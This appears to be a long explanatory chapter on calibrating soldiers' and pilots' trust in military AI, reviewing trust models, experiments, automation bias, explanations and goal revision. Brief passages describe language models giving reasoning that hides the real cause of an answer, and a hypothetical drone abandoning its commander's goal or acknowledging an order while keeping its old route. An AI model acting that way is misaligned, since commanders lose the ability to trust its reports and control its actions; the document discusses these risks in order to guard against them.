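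Suppose the soldier trusts the drone at 67 percent and her colleague at 80 percent. He rates the drone at 20 percent, and her weight for hearsay is 5. His rating adds 5 × 0.8 × (0.67 − 0.20), or about 1.9, to b. Her trust in the drone falls to 51 percent, although she has never seen it fail.

The researchers tested this on 15 pairs of people. In each of 15 sessions, both members of a pair searched ten locations for threats with the help of a drone. One drone was right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Afterwards, each person told the other how much they trusted the drone they had just used, then rated the drone they hadn't used. The model's typical error was 5.7 points for the better drone and 8.2 for the worse one, compared with 8.5 and 10.7 for a model that left out hearsay.

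That comparison somewhat favours the fuller model. It has two extra parameters, and the researchers measured its error on the same ratings they had used to fit it. Participants had also just seen their partner's number when they gave their own. Hearsay very likely still has some effect, and in a real unit it can mislead. A soldier may hear about one failure from three colleagues, and if she counts it as three, she makes the same mistake as a crew that counts one radar track several times.

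Instructors can pass on a reputation too. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* (Wong, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a new display in the submarine combat system that many crews ignored in the early 2010s. One suspected reason is that the course instructors, who were retired chiefs, had managed without such a "fancy" tool and felt that junior crew members could too. This is an anecdote, but it shows how a system can fail to gain users even if it makes no mistakes.

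### What each measure captures

Researchers measure trust in four main ways, and the results don't always agree.

| Measure | What it captures | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after a mission | overall attitude | can ask separately about competence, safety and honesty | gives one score for a period in which trust may have risen and fallen |
| Rating during the task | attitude at that moment | researchers can match it to what the machine has just done | interrupts people, who may ignore the request |
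| Behaviour (follow, check or reject) | reliance | requires no questions | also depends on workload, orders and how hard it is to check |
| Body signals, such as heart rate or eye movements | arousal and attention | continuous and takes no effort | fear, effort and excitement can look the same as a change in trust |

Even a carefully designed questionnaire can measure the wrong thing. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army project that collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to live firing with armed drones and a four-legged robot. The researchers thought existing questionnaires were too general for weapons, so they wrote one with help from experienced soldiers. Among other things, it asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy".

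They then checked statistically which answers went together and found four groups. One concerned how well the device worked and followed the plan, another how dangerous it was, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense as a measure of trust. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or asked about two things at once. A soldier who thinks a drone is accurate but dangerous, for example, can't give one clear answer to "Is the drone accurate and safe?" The team also recorded soldiers with body cameras and microphones as they planned and fought mock battles, and was still analysing the recordings in 2025.

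Measuring trust by behaviour avoids the problem of wording, but behaviour also depends on other things, such as how long a check takes. Suppose the convoy officer believes the route-planning software is right 95 percent of the time, and a bad route would delay her by an hour. If she follows the software without checking, she will lose 3 minutes on average (5 percent of 60). A check that catches every bad route is therefore worth making if it takes one minute, but not if it takes five. Her trust is the same in both cases, but an observer who saw only her behaviour might conclude that she distrusted the software in the first case and trusted it in the second.

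A person's confidence in their own knowledge of the area also affects their behaviour. An evaluator should therefore record how people rate the machine, what they do with its output and whether the output was correct, and note the time of each. Frequent compliance is a good sign only if people comply mostly when the machine is right.

### Rating trust in the middle of a mission

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tested a trust rating that people could give while they worked. The 28 participants, only five of whom had operated drones before, directed four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors in Houston and bring them supplies. Software recommended flight paths, some of them poor. Participants could rate their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 5 at any time, and a prompt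 flashed 30 seconds after each rating.

Participants checked 81 percent of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding. They rejected 96 sets without reading them and accepted only 23 that way. People who had recently given a high rating were more likely to accept without reading, but the link between ratings and behaviour was modest (Cohen's ω, a measure of effect size, was 0.26; researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium). Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was too low, so people had time to check everything whether they trusted it or not. Participants also often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them aloud, which would be difficult for a commander to do with a fighter pilot in combat.

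*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes a later experiment that used the same rating with 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. CAE USA, the defence training company that employs both researchers, paid for the study. Each participant flew four missions in an F-16 simulator with four uncrewed wingmen, and had to tell real enemy radars from decoys. The wingmen's combined sensors produced a confidence score for each of five contacts, and a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. After each decision, participants saw a message showing whether it was correct.

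| | Result |
|---|---|
| Average trust in missions with mostly good recommendations (1 to 5) | 3.82 |
| Average trust in missions with mostly bad recommendations | 2.37 |
| Share of the variation in trust ratings linked to this difference | 46% |
| Correlation between ratings in flight and a questionnaire after each mission | 0.59 |
| Correlation between the questionnaire and correct identification of contacts | 0.41 |
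| Correlation between the questionnaire and following recommendations | 0.48 |

Trust clearly responded to accuracy, but participants had unusually good feedback. In war, a pilot who attacks a suspected radar may not learn for days whether it was a decoy. Trust ratings given in flight were not significantly related to performance. Questionnaire ratings were, but participants gave them after learning how well they had done, so success may have raised trust as much as the reverse.

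The heart-rate results were weaker. The simulator's metal shell blocked much of the wireless signal, and usable data came only from pilots. Their heart rates within 30 seconds of a message about a decision differed from those during the rest of the mission by only about 7 percent of a standard deviation, though the difference was statistically significant. It could also reflect excitement at a hit or disappointment at a miss.

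Pilots scored somewhat higher than the others on a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). But the pilots were also 17 years older on average and had chosen a career that depends on complex machines, so the study can't show whether flying itself made them more trusting.

Scielzo and Lin also conclude that first impressions anchor trust. Missions that began with good recommendations and ended with bad ones produced about as much trust as missions with good recommendations throughout. Similarly, participants in an earlier study by Hartzler and colleagues rejected more good recommendations in missions that had started with poor ones. If this is right, the Beta model has an important flaw, because in it six successes and a failure lead to the same trust in any order.

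However, neither experiment isolates the first impression. In the F-16 study, the mission that began well had three good recommendations out of five and the one that began badly had two, so the amount of good advice differed as well as the order. The paper's table and text also give different orders for two of the missions. In the rescue study, each mission alternated between good and poor periods, so each good period in a mission that started badly came after one more poor period than the corresponding good period in a mission that started well. The Beta model would also predict lower trust in those periods. A cleaner test would give two groups the same successes and failures in opposite orders and compare their trust at the end.

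### One faulty drone among four

A pilot with several uncrewed wingmen has to judge how far to trust each one. In 2009, Keller and Rice found that errors by one automated aid lowered people's trust in reliable aids beside it. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion. Mator and Piper contrast two theories in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. Under component-specific trust, a person judges each aid by its own record, while under system-wide trust, a fault in one aid lowers trust in all of them.

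*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Mator, Joseph Lyons and colleagues looked for the effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator with four drones. In four scenarios, one drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. The pilots had to report the error and later choose one drone to attack an important ground target. They also rated their trust in each drone and how much mental effort it demanded.

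The faulty drone did not significantly reduce trust in the other three, but it required more mental effort. The researchers also gave some drones different names and supposed capabilities, expecting this to help pilots keep their opinions of the drones separate, but it made no significant difference.

The result is encouraging because earlier laboratory work had not used experienced operators in a realistic task. But with 13 people, a simple comparison of each person's ratings has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger, so the study could easily have missed a moderate pull-down effect. The fault was also mild, and a pilot might react differently if a drone attacked the wrong vehicle. Lyons himself told Dolan that others need to repeat the study.

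The pull-down effect is sometimes justified. If one of four drones lags because of a software fault and all four run the same software, the fault is good evidence about the other three, and a pilot who still trusted them fully would be overtrusting them. If the drone lags because of a damaged engine, the pilot has little reason to doubt the others. Pilots can respond sensibly only if somebody tells them which components the drones share.

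### Trust in service

Simulated missions last minutes, but a squadron may use a system for years. The best-known field case is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16. When it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, pulls up, and hands control back to the pilot. The US Air Force began installing it on operational F-16s in 2014.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) examined what led test pilots to trust and accept the system. Test pilots are unusual users because they work with the engineers and see the system activate many times. Ho and colleagues therefore interviewed operational F-16 pilots. In 2017, after the first year of a longer field study, they reported that pilots generally trusted the system. The interviews also covered stories pilots had heard about it. These stories probably matter a great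 deal, since most pilots will never need the system to save them and so have little direct experience to learn from.

The F-16's ground collision avoidance system also has an easier job than a wingman. Pilots almost always want to avoid hitting the ground, so they share the system's objective, and everyone can see when it has prevented a crash. A drone that chooses between targets has neither advantage. Even for the F-16, a year of interviews can't establish how trust develops over a decade. Researchers would learn more if they also recorded how often pilots switched the system off.

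Wong and colleagues report a much worse introduction, in which military users distrusted a poorly tested AI prototype at once and made little use of it. Their trust had not recovered after two weeks of use and several software patches. The one-sentence account, which cites a NATO report, doesn't name the system or give the number of users, so it can't show how common such failures are. It does fit the Navy's wider experience. *Addressing Challenges of Human AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (2025), a set of slides from NIWC Pacific, the naval research centre where Wong works, warns that developing decision aids without user feedback or studies of user performance hurts adoption.

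The Beta model offers one explanation for why patches may not be enough to restore trust. Suppose the soldier from the earlier example sees ten failures in the first few days. Her b rises from 2 to 32 and her trust falls to 11 percent. Even if a patch then makes the software perfect, she needs to see 60 successes before her trust returns to 67 percent. If she has largely stopped using the software, she may not see that many in a year. A well-informed user would give the old failures less weight after the patch only if she had reason to believe it had fixed their cause.

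### What officers say about AI

Many of the officers who will decide whether to use such systems have never worked with one, but surveys can at least record their expectations. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose students the US military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enhanced military technology in an imaginary war and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust working with it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including whether the technology was lethal, how precise it was, who supervised it and how many civilians died. He described the results in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

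Officers trusted the technology more when it did not kill, when people supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. They also trusted it more when it protected both civilians and their own forces, contributed to the mission and complied with international law. Their trust fell sharply when the technology carried out lethal strikes autonomously. Trust also fell when oversight was lacking, even if the description mentioned that China or Russia was adopting similar technology.

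In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. This may be because they grew up with computers, or because they have far less experience of command and of the consequences of misidentifying a target. The survey can't show which of these differences explains the result.

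Because Lushenko varied the features at random, the survey is fairly good evidence of which features change these officers' answers. It is weaker evidence of how much US officers in general trust AI, since he surveyed officers who were available rather than a representative sample. The sample of senior officers was also small, with fewer than 100 people giving more than 800 ratings.

The answers may not describe trust in the machine's performance either. Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a new capability will perform as expected, but complying with international law doesn't make a sensor more accurate. Officers who gave higher ratings for lawful use may have been showing that they approved of the policy, which is closer to moral trust. A staff deciding whether to deploy a weapon needs to know both whether officers expect it to work and whether they approve of how it will be used,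 and should ask about these in separate questions.

The descriptions also told officers how precise the technology was. In the field, officers have to estimate its precision for the situation at hand from experience, reputation and test reports. One respondent wanted precision above 95 percent for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. The survey can't show whether he would notice if the precision of a system he was using fell to 80 percent, or stop relying on it if he noticed.

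## Correcting too much or too little trust

Telling people to be more careful with a system can make them reject its good advice along with the bad. Suppose software gives an officer 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. She follows 90 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones, so she rejects 8 right recommendations and acts on 12 wrong ones. After a warning to be more careful, she follows 70 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. She now acts on only 8 wrong recommendations, but she rejects 24 right ones.

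Her trust has fallen but is no better calibrated, because she still follows correct advice 30 percentage points more often than wrong advice. A remedy improves calibration only if it widens that difference.

### Showing what the system is doing, why, and what it expects

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed that a display should give three levels of information about a software agent. For the convoy's route planner, these might read:

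- what it is doing: "proposing the bridge road"
- why: "shortest travel time; enemy guns not considered"
- what it expects: "arrival at 16:40; 20 percent chance that the bridge is impassable"

The officer would see at once from the middle line that the software has a different objective from hers. But the engineers' work log would not appear on any line, because the software has no access to it. The display can show only what the system used, so people still have to think of what information the system lacks.

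Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the three levels in 2016. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles and chose between two plans from an agent whose preferred plan was sometimes wrong. When the display showed more of the levels, participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more, with no increase in decision time or workload.

More information doesn't always help. Julia Wright and colleagues, also at the Army laboratory, had people supervise a three-vehicle convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. At most 66 percent of the suggestions were right. When participants knew little about the surroundings, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. When the display also showed how old the agent's information was, they went back to accepting more bad suggestions. The researchers thought the extra detail was ambiguous because participants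 had no rule for how old was too old. A unit that displays the age of its data should therefore tell people how to use that information.

Transparency and reliability seem to produce different kinds of trust. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* cites an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust that came mainly from the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust that came from transparency helped them reject its mistakes. However, in a simulated military target-detection task mentioned in the review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the degree of transparency made no significant difference to trust. Transparency may still have been useful, since average trust might not change if a display raises trust when the system is right and lowers it when the system is wrong.

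### Showing how confident the system is

People can use a confidence figure to decide which outputs to check. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter had 30 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions with an aid that diagnosed where ice was forming. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half also saw its confidence as it changed. The second group stalled less often and was quicker to reverse a response that wasn't working.

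The confidence figure has to be accurate, so a system that shows 90 percent should be right about 90 percent of the time. Suppose staff check only the target labels that show less than 90 percent, which leaves 600 labels that show 95 percent unchecked. If the figure is accurate, 30 of those 600 are wrong. If the software is right about them only 80 percent of the time, 120 are wrong.

Li and colleagues found in 2024 that an AI system's inaccurate confidence figures made people rely on it at the wrong times, and that people had difficulty detecting the inaccuracy on their own. Participants who were told that the figures were unreliable noticed the problem but then relied on the system too little, so their decisions didn't improve. It would be better to correct the figures before anyone sees them.

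Developers can correct a system's confidence figures by comparing them with known answers, but the correction may fail when conditions change. Software trained on clear photographs may still show 90 percent confidence in snow, even if it is right less often there. Accurate figures can also be unhelpful. If a system identifies 80 percent of vehicles correctly and shows "80 percent" for every vehicle, nobody can use the figure to decide which vehicles to check.

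### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Many designers hope that people will spot a bad recommendation if they can read the reasons for it. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with product reviews and law-school admission questions, using AI systems about as accurate as the participants. Explanations improved the team's accuracy no more than a confidence figure did, but they made people more likely to accept the AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

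Vasconcelos and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in 2023 with participants who solved mazes using an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out. A route drawn on the maze does this because people can see whether it goes through a wall.

For a military target, a dated photograph with the relevant building outlined is an explanation the reader can check. A paragraph stating that the site's "layout is consistent with a naval facility" offers no such evidence and may only make an outdated label seem better researched.

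Language models make the problem worse because they can write a plausible justification for almost anything. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old now, but an evaluator can still use the method by changing one irrelevant detail, then checking whether the recommendation changes and whether the explanation mentions that detail.

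### Making the person decide first

If an officer records her own answer before she sees the machine's, she can't copy it, and any disagreement becomes visible. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared designs of this kind with ordinary explanations. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced agreement with wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it. Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a unit that chooses software by user satisfaction may pick a design that does less to prevent overreliance.

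Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. By the standard of the officer's 100 recommendations, deciding first lowered reliance on the tool without clearly calibrating it. The procedure therefore needs another step, in which both sides return to the evidence when they disagree.

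The radiologists took no longer when they decided first, which is encouraging for reviews of buildings or intelligence reports. But the procedure is unsuitable when a missile will arrive in 28 seconds. It also does little for someone with no information of her own, since her first answer will be a guess.

### What experience does

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people's trust in AI does not simply become better calibrated as they learn more about it, which makes training harder to plan. They studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers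 randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the source had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little background know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognise its limits. The rate also varied with skill at the task, from about 18 percent among participants who got every practice aircraft right to more than 25 percent among those who got none right.

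Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The curve therefore shows how easily the advice swayed people, and only partly how well they judged it. There is also little data at the top end, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The study did not assign people to gain experience, so something else about experienced people may explain their caution.

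Job experience doesn't reliably protect people from trusting automation too much. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, but also a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems the automation didn't report.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI advice.

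| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, as a share of rounds in which the advice was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed their answer when the source was "extensively tested" (AI or human) | 8.5% | 11.7% |
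| Changed their answer when the source was still in testing (AI or human) | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets were less than half as likely to accept wrong advice, and they paid attention to how well tested its source was. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it couldn't improve their scores here because the advice was equally likely to be right under either description of the source.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds. Since only about half the advice was correct, they would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. But the count probably includes rounds in which participants already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. If so, it is weak evidence about whether cadets trust AI too little.

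West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and the headline in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* credits training with the result. But the researchers tested nobody before and after a course. They acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference, and there are several other possible explanations:

- West Point selects its students, who may have been more careful before they arrived.
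- The public group came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.
- The cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public's practice score was close to what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.
- Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and they may have been the more diligent ones.

The researchers adjusted statistically for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background in AI, and the difference remained. But they could not adjust for differences that nobody measured, such as motivation. In the same analysis, people with more background in AI were not significantly less likely to accept wrong advice, which does not fit well with the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets. Researchers could test this idea better by randomly choosing half of a class to take the course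 first, then testing everyone before the other half takes it.

Even if the training works, it may be hard to extend. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the US military today. The cadets also identified aircraft in an online survey, without lives at stake or a commander waiting for an answer.

### Training with deliberate failures

A small experiment that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008 provides better evidence for letting people experience an aid's failures during training. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers told some of them that the aid could fail, and let others experience failures during practice. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the information behind the aid's diagnoses. Following a wrong diagnosis teaches people which gauge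 would have shown the error, while a warning is easy to forget.

The experiment doesn't show how long the habit lasts. A crew that sees no failures for a year may stop checking again, so instructors could keep planting errors after the course. Airport security staff already work this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

If software makes one error in 1,000 recommendations and a reviewer sees 100 per shift, she will meet a real error about once every ten shifts. If instructors plant two false recommendations per shift, she will see 20 planted errors for every real one, and they can measure how many she catches. But they have to make sure nobody acts on a planted target. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who learns to spot tanks in car parks may still miss a school with an old military label.

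Planted errors can also reduce trust too much. If instructors make the aid fail in a third of the exercises, crews may expect it to fail as often in service. Instructors should reveal each planted error after the exercise and tell the crew the aid's real error rate.

*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) recommends introducing AI gradually and monitoring operators as well as software. It is an opinion article without its own experiment, but it makes the useful point that people may take less care when they have a safeguard. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, have tended to drive faster and closer to the car in front. Similarly, a crew with a new warning display may check less when no warning appears, as some staff apparently did before the strike on Minab.

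### Repairing trust after an error

After a visible mistake, people may abandon a system that still performs better than they do. Developers have tried four main ways to repair trust. Three are messages that people write for the system, which are an apology, an explanation of what went wrong, and a promise to do better. The fourth is a correction that people can see.

Messages meant to restore trust can work if they come at the right time. In 2015, Robinette and colleagues had 319 people follow a robot through a simulated office evacuation after it had made a mistake. An apology, a promise or an extra reason to trust the robot restored trust when given as the robot next asked people to follow it, but not when given straight after the mistake. Repeated errors weaken the effect. In 2023, Esterwood and Robert found that no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored people's view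 of a robot that had failed several times, and denials did worst.

The main danger in correcting distrust is that people may come to trust a machine more than they should, as Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of Fort Sill, a US Army post, with the help of an automated detector. After seeing the detector make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why it might make errors, the students trusted and relied on it again, even when this was unwarranted.

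When nobody has fixed a system, an apology for its errors reduces the user's distrust, which was a useful warning. Suppose a scouting robot misses 30 percent of gunmen, and a soldier relies on it in only 40 of 100 buildings that each contain one gunman. The robot will miss 12 gunmen in those 40 buildings. If a well-written apology persuades her to rely on it in 80 buildings, her trust score will improve, but the robot will miss 24 gunmen where she relies on it.

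A visible correction is safer because it gives people evidence about the system. Berger and colleagues reported in 2021 that people relied more on an algorithm that had made errors if they could see it improve with experience. The developer of a military system could test the corrected version in front of the crew, using the case it failed and similar cases that the developer has not seen. The crew should continue to distrust the system if the new version fails, and even if it succeeds, they still need to know which conditions the test did not cover.

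### Whether a more reliable system can be more dangerous

John Zerilli and colleagues argue that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly but not perfectly reliable. People pay attention to a system that often fails, but when a system almost never fails, they stop checking it and lose practice at doing the task themselves. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that training can remove this tendency. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that supports part of the argument. People followed more wrong advice from automation when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

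Greater reliability can do harm only within a certain range. In the earlier comparison of two models, the one that was right only 80 percent of the time left the team with wrong answers in just 2 percent of cases, because people caught most of its mistakes. The more accurate model did worse because people missed most of its mistakes. But a model that is wrong less than 2 percent of the time is safer than the first even if nobody checks it, so the range here is between 80 and 98 percent. Zerilli and colleagues similarly think the danger disappears once a system is close enough to perfect.

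A military buyer may not know in which conditions a system stops being reliable, because a high average can hide much worse results in snow, for example. Ordinary experiments can't show this either, because most participants would never see a failure in a system that fails once in 1,000 uses.

Zerilli and colleagues recommend dividing work so that people keep a demanding part and the machine does only what it does better than they do. They cite New Zealand's accident-compensation agency, which designed software to approve simple claims but not to reject any, leaving staff to decide the rest. A headquarters could likewise let software remove buildings from a target list but never add them, though an enemy who knew the rule could exploit it by disguising a barracks as a clinic.

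### When people and machine make the same mistakes

Even perfectly calibrated trust can't help when both the person and the machine are wrong. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI system. Showing the system's confidence helped people judge when to follow it, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. The researchers suggested that participants had too little information that the system lacked.

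Suppose a reviewer and a machine are each right 80 percent of the time, and the reviewer always knows which of them to believe. Her accuracy then depends on how strongly their errors correlate:

| Correlation between their errors | Cases in which at least one is right |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 96% |
| 0.41 | 89% |
| 0.60 | 86% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 80% |

The two middle values come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which compared people and AI models on questions about AI safety. People's errors correlated with models' errors at 0.41, while the errors of two different models correlated at 0.60. A person was therefore a more useful check on a model than a second model was, at least in that test. An army that replaces its human reviewers with another AI system may gain less protection than it expects.

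People also tend to count shared evidence twice, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that some distrust can then be useful. For example, a reviewer might be right 84 percent of the time and an AI system 76 percent of the time, and she might already have 90 percent of the system's evidence. If she treats all of the system's evidence as new, the paper's formula puts her accuracy at about 83 percent when she gives it full weight and 84 percent when she gives it a quarter of that weight. Persuading her to trust the system fully would therefore make her slightly less accurate.

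Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from 643 people who had answered multiple-choice questions with AI help. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, correcting this underweighting added about 2.6 points for people who used the stronger model, GPT-4o, and almost nothing for those who used the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Before paying for a programme to calibrate trust, a unit could use the same method to estimate how much the programme would improve accuracy.

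Estimating how much calibrating trust can help requires a record of the cases in which the reviewers and the software were both wrong. If each misses 20 of 100 mislabelled buildings, and 15 of those are the same buildings, calibrating the reviewers' trust can help with at most 5 of the 20 they miss. Catching the other 15 requires evidence that neither has, such as a recent photograph.

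## Keeping objectives shared as conditions change

A recent photograph can reveal an error that both the reviewer and the software missed, but it helps the mission only if both then act differently. Suppose software is steering the lead vehicle of the convoy when shelling forces the field hospital to move to another village. The officer hears about the move on the radio, but nobody updates the software's destination, so it keeps driving towards the hospital's old site.

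### A routine for revising the objective

A team can prepare for such changes by agreeing on a routine before it sets out:

1. Notice the change. The team writes down a few expectations that would fail if the situation changed, such as "the hospital answers the radio every half hour". Either side can report that one has failed.
2. Tell the other side what changed, who observed it and when.
3. Revise the objective or its limits. If the hospital moves, the destination changes. If the enemy guns move, the destination stays the same and only the area to avoid changes. Each revision gets a number, so that nobody has to guess which one is current.
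4. Confirm that both sides hold the revision.
5. If they don't, withdraw the machine's permission to act by itself.

People have long had trouble telling their teammates when conditions change. In the battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, an American A-10 aircraft attacked a US Marine unit by mistake. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, blame reliance on radio without face-to-face briefings. The military's own investigation found that the air controller who approved the attack didn't know that another Marine company had moved ahead of his own. AI played no part, but a drone with outdated troop positions could make the same mistake.

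When soldiers explain an order back to their commander, a confirmation brief covers what they have to achieve, and a back brief covers how they will do it, including routes, risks and timings. With software, a good check is to have it show what it would do where the old and new objectives call for different actions. If the destination has changed from an old hospital to a new one, the officer could ask which way it will turn at the crossroads where the two routes split. This is better than having the software repeat the order, which proves very little because a program can return "revision 4 received" and keep to its old route.

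Withdrawing permission has to leave the machine in a safe state. If the software simply stopped the lead vehicle, it might stop in full view of the guns, so the team needs to choose a fallback along with the objective, such as a driver taking the wheel. It also makes sense to let anyone suspend the permission but only one named person restore it, because a needless suspension usually causes a delay, while a mistaken restoration could send the wounded to the wrong village.

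Teams may neglect the routine if they settle the division of labour only once. Bei Yan of the Stevens Institute of Technology argues that a fixed division works only while tasks are stable, according to Neuroscience News' *Alignment is the Secret to Human-AI Teamwork*. She thinks people who work with a system over time learn when their own judgement should take precedence. Her examples come from civilian work such as financial trading, but a military team could get some of this experience from rehearsals in which the objective changes halfway through.

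### When the machine proposes a new goal

Some systems can help revise the objective. In goal reasoning, a system predicts what should happen if its plan is working and compares the prediction with what it observes. If they differ, it looks for an explanation, proposes a goal that fits the explanation, and decides whether the new goal should replace the old one. In 2010 Molineaux, Klenk and Aha described ARTUE, a system that did this in a US Navy training simulation.

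The convoy example shows why goal reasoning could be useful. When the software detects none of the radio traffic it expects from the hospital, it infers that the hospital has moved and proposes finding the new location before the convoy drives any further. Software without goal reasoning would look for the fastest road to the old location. Pfaff (2026) likewise suggests in *From Reliability to Fit* that a system focused on adaptation might check whether it had the right goals in the first place.

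The system may abandon a goal the commander meant to keep. Suppose a commander wants to know whether anyone uses a bridge before her troops cross it at dawn. She orders a drone to watch the bridge but doesn't include the reason. The drone predicts vehicles but detects none for three hours, so it classifies the bridge as out of use and moves to a busy road nearby to collect more information. The absence of traffic was the information she wanted, and now nobody is watching the bridge.

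Recording the reason with the goal would help, and so would a rule about which changes need a person's approval:

| Change | Example | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|
| Means | fly higher to avoid cloud | the drone |
| Extra task that leaves the main goal intact | photograph a truck within view | the drone, if it reports this |
| Replacing or dropping a goal | leave the bridge to watch the road | the commander |
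| Legal limits and protected places | enter the area around a clinic | nobody in the team |

A series of small changes can still lead the drone far from its purpose. It might go from watching the bridge to watching nearby traffic, and then to following one suspicious truck until it is 40 kilometres away. Each change looks reasonable compared with the previous one, so the team should compare every proposal with the commander's original intent and not just with the latest revision.

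### Detecting drift with a running sum

An expectation such as a radio call every half hour can catch a sudden change but not a slow one, as when an enemy gradually repaints its trucks and the software misidentifies a few more each week. To detect this kind of concept drift, a unit can keep a running sum of confirmed errors. The statistician E. S. Page described the method, now known as CUSUM, in 1954.

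The sum starts at zero. Each time the unit learns the truth about a case, it adds 0.9 to the sum if the software was wrong and subtracts 0.1 if the software was right. If the result is below zero, the unit resets the sum to zero. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches 2.

| Confirmed cases | Result | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.9 |
| 2 to 6 | all correct | 0.4 |
| 7 | wrong | 1.3 |
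| 8 and 9 | both correct | 1.1 |
| 10 | wrong | 2.0, alarm |

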